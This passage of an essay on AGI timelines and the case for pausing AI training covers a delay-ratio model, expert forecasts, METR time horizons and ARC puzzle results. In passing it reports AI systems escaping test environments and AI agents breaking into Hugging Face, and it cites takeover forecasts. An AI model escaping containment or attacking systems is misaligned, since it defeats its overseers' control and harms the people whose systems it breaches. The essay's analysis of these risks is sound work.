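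Chollet also blamed OpenAI for a burst of excitement about LLMs, which he said had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He considers LLMs an off-ramp from the road to AGI, and he complained that the new resources were going to them instead of everything else. He said that in 2015 or 2016 a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

Chollet's figure of five to ten years is hard to take literally. If everybody was still publishing in 2020, only four years had passed when he spoke, so the loss by then would have been four years even if nobody had made any progress towards AGI. The rest must be delay still to come, unless Chollet assumes that the money would have bought much faster progress elsewhere. He gave no calculation, and the number is best read as a strong opinion from someone who knows the field.

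If Chollet is roughly right, the LLM boom has already delayed AGI by more than any proposed pause of fixed length would. People who fear AGI should then want the boom to continue, while Chollet, who wants progress towards AGI, has a reason to welcome an interruption.

How much of the damage a pause would undo depends on which of the causes Chollet gave was responsible. Afifi-Sabet repeated his claim in 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but mentioned only the funding. A pause might free some of that funding, but it would not make companies publish their research. It could make them more secretive, because if nobody may train a larger model, a better method is the main advantage a company can have over its rivals.

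Byrnes agrees with Chollet that open publication brings AGI sooner, so he wants less of it. He asked AI researchers to keep ideas relevant to transformative AI to themselves, and asked their managers not to base pay and promotion on publications. He noted that researchers in almost every other private industry publish far less, such as those at the rocket company SpaceX. He doubted that asking nicely would gain much time. By Chollet's account, OpenAI had already changed the whole field's publishing habits, for commercial reasons.

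### Who pays for the alternatives?

Chollet's complaint about money has some support. EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* argues that the flow of capital has encouraged companies to seek improvement almost entirely through larger models and longer training runs. The blog post that quotes Chollet also warns that companies may keep spending on LLMs because they can't bear to write off what they have already invested, leaving other directions unexplored. It also quotes LeCun's advice that research labs shield promising but unusual work from senior managers, because six-month milestones never produce breakthroughs. A company that must earn back the cost of its data centres will find that advice hard to follow.

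In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that LLMs hold back other approaches because, as long as more computing power keeps improving LLMs, the leading labs don't need a new approach and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion in which the labs would try existing proposals until one worked.

Alexander's purpose was to show that doubts about LLMs are no reason to relax, and he did so with a rule of thumb known as Lindy's Law. If all one knows is that T years have passed since the last breakthrough of a certain size, the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next is

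T / (T + t).

LLMs date from 2017, so in 2026 T is nine years. The chance of waiting more than nine years for an equally large breakthrough is 9/18, or one half. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, which leaves a 25 percent chance of one within three years. The rule uses no knowledge about AI, and a breakthrough as large as the LLM need not be the one that leads to AGI. Still, it shows that needing one more paradigm is little reason to assume AGI is far away.

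His account of stalled scaling is a problem for advocates of a pause, because a legal limit on training runs might push labs to look for alternatives just as a technical limit would. But a lab waiting for a pause to end can expect to return to scaling, so it has less need of an alternative than a lab that finds scaling no longer works.

Other approaches do get money. In *Beyond scaling*, a post on a developers' blogging site, auryth writes that LeCun has bet $1.03 billion on the belief that language models that produce text one piece at a time are fundamentally wrong. auryth also cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who calls the present an "age of research". Chollet used his 2024 interview to publicise a million-dollar prize for solving his puzzles.

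A billion dollars is not much beside what the industry spends on LLMs, but a small share of spending can still be more than other approaches would have received without LLMs. Chollet complained that new resources were going to LLMs instead of other things, but many of those resources exist only because investors saw LLMs as a product people would pay for. On his own figures, if the field has grown a thousandfold since 2015 and only one percent of it works on other approaches, that is still ten times as many people as the entire field had then. Showing that LLMs left the alternatives with fewer resources would require a comparison with a world in which LLMs never took off, where there might have been far less money for any approach.

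Investment in LLMs also pays for equipment that later kinds of AI could use. Alexander notes that five years passed between the invention of the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. They would not have to repeat this for a new approach, because the data centres already exist. If he is right, LLM investment has brought AGI closer even if no LLM ever produces a useful idea. A pause wouldn't remove existing data centres, though a long one might discourage companies from building more.

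### The delay ratio

These influences have opposing effects, which can be combined into a delay ratio, the number of months AGI is delayed for each month of pause. A ratio of 1 means AGI is delayed by as long as the pause lasts, 0 means it is not delayed, and a negative ratio means the pause brings AGI closer.

Take one month of normal progress towards AGI, call it 1.0, and split it into three parts:

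- *a* is the part that comes from scaling.
- *b* is the part that comes from the research help of models not yet trained.
- *c* is everything else, such as new ideas and small experiments.

So a + b + c = 1. A pause removes a and b and leaves c. It also frees people and computing power, some of which go into other work that leads to AGI. Call the extra progress from this diverted effort e. In each month of the pause, the world then makes c + e months of normal progress instead of one, and the shortfall is the delay:

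delay ratio = 1 − (c + e).

Because a + b + c = 1, this equals a + b − e. A pause delays AGI if it stops more progress than it causes elsewhere.

The letters a and b correspond to the two ways in which LLMs can bring AGI closer. Someone who believes that LLMs will not become AGI sets a to zero, at least if AGI will not need large training runs during the pause. Someone who believes that they don't help researchers sets b to zero, and the claim that they draw away money and talent is a reason to make e large. The numbers in this table are purely illustrative:

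| Assumption | a | b | c | e | Delay ratio | Effect of a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs lead to AGI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | AGI 7.2 months later |
| LLMs are a dead end but good research assistants | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | AGI 1.2 months later |
| LLMs are a dead end and no help, and nobody changes field | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| LLMs are a dead end, help a little, and occupy people who would do better elsewhere | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.2 | −0.15 | AGI 1.8 months earlier |

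Even in the first case, where LLMs lead to AGI, a year's pause gains only a little over seven months. In the last case, the pause has the effect Byrnes fears. A sceptic who thinks LLMs are a dead end but good research assistants falls between these cases, and would gain a little over a month from a year's pause. That may be too little to justify the pause, but the sceptic can't call it pointless on principle. When a is zero, whether a pause gains any time depends only on whether b is larger than e.

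It is easy to overestimate b, because researchers would keep the assistants they already have, and the help they get from these belongs in c. They would lose only what the next models would have added, which is close to nothing at the start of a pause and grows as the missing models accumulate. Suppose that a is zero, that e stays at 0.1, and that b starts at zero and rises by 0.01 each month. The pause would then bring AGI closer during its first ten months, and it would have delayed AGI overall only after 20 months. A short pause could therefore be counterproductive under the same assumptions that make a long one useful.

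This calculation leaves out what happens after the pause. Research assistants would remain behind for a while, which would lengthen the delay, but developers could use chips acquired during the pause to catch up on scaling, which would shorten it. If developers recovered half of the lost scaling in the first case, *a* would in effect be 0.25, and the 12-month pause would delay AGI by 4.2 months instead of 7.2.

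The value of e is the most speculative, and a sceptic needs it to be large to argue that a pause does harm. Researchers freed by a pause would bring AGI closer only if they moved to the approach that will produce it. People who have spent years on LLMs may well spend a pause making small LLMs more efficient, which the sceptic thinks does not lead to AGI. Others might not work on capabilities at all. When Anthropic put off its next pretraining run in November 2026, it moved staff to safety and security projects. But a company that delays a run for safety is a poor guide to what its rivals would do if a government forced them to stop. The value of e could also be negative, if lower profits and the loss of large experiments slowed other research more than the diverted effort sped it up.

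A lab that expects to resume training in six months has little reason to retrain its staff or commit to an unproven idea. An open-ended pause would give it a much stronger reason to switch to a new approach, but by the time that work was under way, researchers would also lack the generation or two of better assistants that continued training would have produced.

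## How far off is AGI, on the forecasts and the measured trends?

Ng's estimate of 30 to 50 years, counted from 2023, would put AGI between 2053 and 2073. Two large expert surveys published in 2026 have headline dates of 2042 and 2050, while some well-known forecasters think AI could take over AI research itself in 2027. These dates differ partly because the forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they answered different questions.

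### What each group was forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers collected between 20 April and 11 May. The survey counted a system as AGI if it was on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperformed a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

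The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It released its latest results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before most of the agents described above existed. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042. AI Impacts defines this as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked about the year every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098.

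An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also take over every occupation, and the forecast dates for the two should be close. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the dates are 56 years apart. If rewording the question can change the forecast that much, neither date deserves much weight by itself.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who enters one, has two widely quoted questions about AGI. On 26 July 2026 its list of questions showed combined forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. To meet the second, harder definition, a system must also be skilled at robotics. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says this definition may be too strict, because robotics lags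 behind the rest of AI, and also too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights.

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts some of the earliest dates for AGI. Kokotajlo discussed them with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in the 27 November episode of Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it may take until 2028 or 2029, and he expects progress to become dramatically faster afterwards. He puts the chance that AI research enters such a feedback loop within three years at more than 50 percent, while Erdil puts it at 10 to 20 percent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

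Others brought their dates forward in November after METR published its findings about Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi (thezvi) puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

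Company leaders tend to give early dates and loose definitions. Dario Amodei expects systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Zvi, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he told Patel there was a 90 percent chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Patel's own forecast is that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, as he discussed on The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

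### Why the dates differ

An AI that can automate AI research but is mediocre at legal work would reach Kokotajlo's milestone but fail the institute's test. The institute's test is stricter than a decision about a pause requires, because less capable systems have already escaped from their test environments.

At the other extreme, existing systems arguably already meet some definitions of AGI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 published researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent thought such a system already existed. Another 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five, so 66 percent of the sample put AGI no more than five years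 away. The sample is small, but the result shows that a date for AGI means little unless the definition is given with it.

Some forecasts also depend on conditions that people leave out when they quote the date. The institute's 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. AI Impacts asks researchers to assume that science continues undisrupted, and Kokotajlo assumes that nobody substantially slows the companies down. The last two conditions fit the argument about a pause, because premise 2 is about when AGI would arrive without one. But it would be circular to reject a pause because AGI is distant if the forecast already allowed for a pause.

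Forecasts also depend on who makes them. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at six leading venues. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 of them. Portfolio notes that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at those venues. Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI. Company leaders have seen models that nobody else has, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders.

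Some people extend a measured trend, and others rely mainly on judgement. The AI Futures Project builds mathematical models of AI progress, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. A December 2025 version added electricity shortages, delays in building data centres and limits on chip supply. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that this version gave May 2031 for an AI that writes software almost by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than the project's earlier model.

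Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400 percent, and that at this rate it would equal the world's economic output in 2028. Nobody expects this, so everyone who extends an exponential trend must judge when it will slow. Experts who expect AGI in 2050 may think the trends in AI will slow early, or that they measure too little of what AGI requires. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about how much AI's contribution to AI research will accelerate the trend.

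### How much near-term risk a late median allows

To turn the institute's figures into a plain forecast, multiply the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 by the chance that it arrives by a given year if it does:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50 percent in about 2057. That is within Ng's range, so an opponent of a pause could fairly cite this panel in support. But the same answers imply about a 20 percent chance of AGI before 2040, even on a definition that is hard to meet.

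These figures come from multiplying two medians, and the result can differ from the median of the experts' own forecasts. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100, 80 and 60 percent, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 10, 90 and 50 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, whose product is 40 percent. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 10, 72 and 30 percent, with a median of 30. The real panel's median for 2050 could likewise be some way above or below 40 percent.

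Several other forecasts include a probability for an earlier date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the forecasts from the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. The 80,000 Hours review includes a 2022 survey of 33 superforecasters, who used the same definition as Metaculus. An undated Metaculus reading comes from Longterm Wiki, a reference site that is a weak source because it is machine-written.

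| Who | What they forecast | 50 percent chance by | Chance of an earlier arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all non-physical work | about 2057 (implied) | 20 percent by 2039 (implied) |
| Researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 | machines better than people at every task | 2047 | 10 percent by 2027 |
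| The same researchers | all occupations automatable | 2116 | 10 percent by 2037 |
| Superforecasters in the 80,000 Hours review, 2022 | Metaculus's definition of AGI | later than 2048 | 25 percent by 2048 |
| Metaculus forecasters, from Longterm Wiki | AGI | 2031 | 25 percent by 2027 |
| Erdil, speaking to Patel, 2026 | full automation | 2040 | 10 to 20 percent for a research feedback loop within three years |

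In 2023 the researchers' median forecast for machines that beat people at every task was 24 years, but they gave a 10 percent chance that it would take only four. Their median for the automation of all occupations was 93 years, and even so they gave a 10 percent chance that it would happen within 14.

Erdil is the clearest example of someone who has a late median forecast for AGI but takes the next few years seriously. He thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities don't differ hugely and that, on either one, society needs a plan it doesn't have. His predictions for 2027 include robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop.

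### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence for early AGI dates is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* summarizes it. METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, which took them from one second to 16 hours. It then gave each model software that let it use tools, had it attempt every task about eight times, and recorded how often it succeeded.

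A model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and k sets how steeply that chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. METR can read an 80 percent horizon off the same curve. A horizon of three hours does not mean that the model works for three hours. It may finish in minutes a task that takes a person an afternoon.

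The table shows METR's results alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates the index and is the source of the index figures. The first three horizons come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

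| OpenAI model | Released | 50 percent time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | 167 |

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. The latest figure, from November 2026, is 3.6 months.

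By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the newest models well. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few were left that could show its limit. Lee reports that METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, the length of the longest tasks. METR called estimates above that length unreliable with those tasks, because they depend on the assumed shape of the curve where there is no data to check it.

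*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a revision published for METR on 20 November, adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. These let METR report time horizons of about a work week. METR estimated how long people would need for the added tasks, so the newest readings may be less reliable than the early ones.

The Epoch index does not depend on human working times. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on it rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year would mean one doubling every four months, close to METR's own figure. The agreement is reassuring, but it does not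 independently confirm that figure, because the rule comes from models that METR had already tested.

If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a work year of 2,000 hours after 5.6 more doublings, in about July 2028. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would get there in early 2030. Calculations like this make dates around 2028 seem natural to people who extrapolate. However, they estimate when AI could do year-long software and research tasks, and neither measure has a value that marks AGI.

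### Reasons to discount the trends

A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for most jobs. In May, Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, about a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. With h set to 16 hours, the formula above gives a horizon of about 70 minutes at a 90 percent success rate and only four minutes at 99 percent. The last two figures require extending the curve further than METR's data can support, but they show how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Still, if the steepness of the curve stays the same, all of these horizons double at the same rate. Requiring higher reliability would then delay each milestone by some number of doublings without slowing the trend.

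Another objection is that METR's tasks may not represent other kinds of work. METR acknowledged in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that its original tasks all involved software or research, and that AI's abilities vary greatly across types of work. The tasks are also well-defined, self-contained and easy to grade. Lee contrasts them with tasks in ordinary workplaces, where the work often depends on other people, the goal may change halfway, and colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well.

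METR's November revision supports this objection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so it may improve judgement much more slowly than coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

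Naam bases his objection on records of actual work at AI companies. In September and November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its models completed internal tasks of different lengths, and Google published similar ones. Naam calculates from these figures an 80 percent horizon of about nine minutes at Google. He gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. METR had expected some gap, because it times generally skilled people, and a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster.

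A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which OpenAI would close in about 18 months if horizons on real work double as fast as METR's. Naam's more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. But four months is a short period, and as the models improve, employees may give them harder and vaguer work, which would lower the success rate. Continued slow growth through 2027 would be strong evidence for later AGI dates.

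Wiblin calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Attempts to measure it include simulated vending-machine businesses, a "village" of AI agents that organise live events, and a real café and shop with AI managers that deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. In a review recorded in July, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he concluded that the year's evidence for faster progress was impressive but less decisive than it first appeared.

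Businesses have also been slow to hand work over to AI. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued in May that a new record for Mythos Preview would not by itself persuade American companies to put AI in control. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes a trial that let Walmart customers buy goods through OpenAI's chatbot. The results were underwhelming, although Walmart's own chatbot did well. If agents were close to matching good employees, companies would probably be adopting them faster. But slow adoption is only indirect evidence about ability, since companies also hesitate over trust, liability and the cost of reorganising. Observer estimates that even if all progress stopped, the effects of AI already in use would take more than a decade to work through the economy. A system could also be dangerous before anyone outside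 the laboratory that built it becomes a customer.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Much of the recent progress has come from enormous increases in computing power, and companies cannot keep multiplying their spending indefinitely. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowing by November 2026, but this doesn't test a forecast about 2027.

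### How earlier forecasts turned out

Surveyed researchers have repeatedly moved their dates closer. In the AI Impacts surveys, the year with a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Over those eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. On Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI fell from 50 years in 2020 to about five, according to Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline*. Erdil has also moved his forecast much closer. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion held while Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI, Erdil's median for the automation of 99 percent of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, compared with four for Kokotajlo.

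Experts have also underestimated progress on benchmarks. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, METR's longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The median expert expected an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If GPT-6 Astra's success rate falls with task length about as steeply as Mythos Preview's, a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours implies an 80 percent horizon of nearly eight hours already.

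Forecasts have also overestimated the speed of progress. Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true at Anthropic, but admitted it was not yet true everywhere.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast that anyone can now check. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the forecast has AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. In February 2026 the project graded its own forecast and estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. At that pace, the 27 months from publication to mid-2027 would become about 40, which would put human-level AI in the second half of 2028. Observer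 reports that the project's revised range was 2029 to 2032.

By November the project's dates had moved forward again. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic came several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. On that measure the scenario seemed too slow, although in February it had looked about 50 percent too fast.

Kokotajlo's reputation rests on an earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in 2021. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, considers most of it correct up to early 2025. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. This is a remarkable record for predicting the next few years of AI, but none of those predictions was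 about when AGI would arrive.

Forecasters have revised their AGI dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individual forecasters, so a change in who took part cannot distort the result. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. Nearly all who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, and everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The Metaculus median, however, moved later in 2026. Longterm Wiki gives it as November 2027 in January, probably for the easier question, and by July Metaculus showed August 2028. A forecaster who could predict the direction of the next revision should make it now, but this record gives little help in predicting it.

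Forecasts that put AGI too early are easier to spot than those that put it too late. Musk's prediction failed on a known date, but nobody can yet refute a forecast of 2061. The evidence that experts have put AGI too late is that they have moved their own forecasts earlier and that AI has passed benchmarks sooner than expected, which can happen without bringing AGI much nearer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts necessarily have no track record at predicting AGI itself.

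## Can language models become AGI?

Anyone who extends the trend in time horizons to AGI assumes that AGI needs only more of what METR's tasks measure. LLM sceptics think it also needs abilities that language models will never acquire, however high their scores rise. Many researchers share this view. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people in the field for a March 2025 report, and 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

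### What language models might lack

Yann LeCun's best-known argument is that text carries too little information about the world for a system to learn from it how the world works. He compares an LLM's training data with what a young child sees. A large LLM learns from about 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments it predicts. At three bytes per token, that is 60 trillion bytes, which a person would need several hundred thousand years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 trillion bytes through the eyes alone, about twice as much as the LLM. LeCun has also done the calculation with 20 million bytes a second, which gives the child nearly twenty times as much.

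The number of bytes in a dataset is a poor measure of how much can be learned from it. A child sees almost the same thing from one moment to the next, while text leaves out most of that repetition. People blind from birth miss nearly all of this visual data and still learn to reason about the world. The argument also applies only to models trained on text alone, and developers now train frontier models on images as well.

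LeCun's second argument is that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a machine needs far more practice. He takes this as a sign that people learn in a way that current AI does not. The two arguments partly weaken each other, because if a teenager learns quickly thanks to years of watching the world, the difference may lie in the earlier data and not in the method of learning.

In 2023 LeCun also argued that errors build up when a system produces text one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

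(1 − e)^n.

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens less than once in 20,000 attempts. The calculation is right, but models now often notice and correct their mistakes, especially when they can run a program and see it fail. If errors accumulated as LeCun assumed, no model could complete a task that takes a person a week.

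François Chollet objects that LLMs adapt poorly to problems unlike any they have seen because, in his account, they store a huge number of patterns for solving problems, then recall and recombine them. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a system can be very skilled at a task without being very intelligent if it has practised on millions of similar cases. In an August 2024 keynote, he attributed much of LLMs' apparent progress to human annotators who fix one failure after another, which requires ever more human work. He prefers to combine neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a few examples.

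Others point out that models do not keep learning after training. A new accountant remembers corrections and is much better after six months, but an LLM starts every job with the same weights. Patel has made this argument, as has Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who told Patel that AGI is about a decade away. Developers get around the problem by letting agents write notes and read them later. Notes work well for facts but less well for skills, just as it is hard to learn to swim from a book.

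### Two tasks that models were not supposed to manage

Sceptics have sometimes named a task that language models would remain unable to do. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that everybody knows an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it from text. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly the following year. LeCun was wrong about what a model could answer, though he can reply that answering correctly is not the same as understanding tables.

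In 2024, the researcher who thought alignment work without new models would turn into philosophy proposed a more practical test. A user would ask an AI to make a sphere in Blender, a free 3D graphics program. The AI would have to find the right website, download and install Blender, and work out how to use it. The researcher said no existing model could do this, and was pretty sure that no later GPT built on the same principles could either.

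Current agents can almost certainly install Blender and add a sphere, judging from harder tasks they have completed. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, required far longer chains of steps on unfamiliar systems. With a command line, installing Blender takes one command, and adding a sphere takes one line of a script. Using a screen and mouse is harder for agents, but they have improved at it. *OSWorld* (Xie et al., 2024) introduced a collection of 369 tasks on ordinary computers, of which people completed 72 percent and the best model at the time 12 percent. OpenAI reported 75 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

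The researcher considered the sphere only about 1 percent of the way to a dangerous level of ability, so passing the test does not mean catastrophe is close. But the essay's larger claim was that LLMs would never gain agency, because they fail at multi-step plans, reacting to changing conditions and communicating with others. The researcher's confidence that a pause was unnecessary depended heavily on this claim, which proved wrong within about two years.

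### The ARC puzzles

Chollet has put the most work into making his doubt testable. In 2019 he published the first set of ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to other puzzles should help little.

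The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. Its score also depends on efficiency, so a system that needs many more moves than a person gets little credit even if it finishes. The human figure below for the first version comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris and colleagues, 2024), which tested people recruited online.

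| Test | Released | People | An early AI score | A later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 64 percent on average | about 5 percent (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 60 percent on average; at least two people solved each puzzle | about 4 percent (o3, 2025) | 84.6 percent (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | people can solve every game | 0.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7 or 99.9 percent (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

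In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored between 76 and 87 percent on the first test, depending on how much computing power it used for each puzzle, up from 32 percent for OpenAI's o1. Both are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Chollet acknowledged o3 as a significant breakthrough.

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that describes the state of the game, records what has happened and carries out the model's moves. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra scored 62.7 percent. With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model works with, it scored 99.9 percent on the same day. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*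 (2026), the foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so better handling of its record of the game was enough to raise its score by 37 points. At least in games of this size, a good record can make up for much of what a model lacks because its weights do not change after training. But a game is much shorter than six months in an accounting office, and a record of six months' work might be hard to use.

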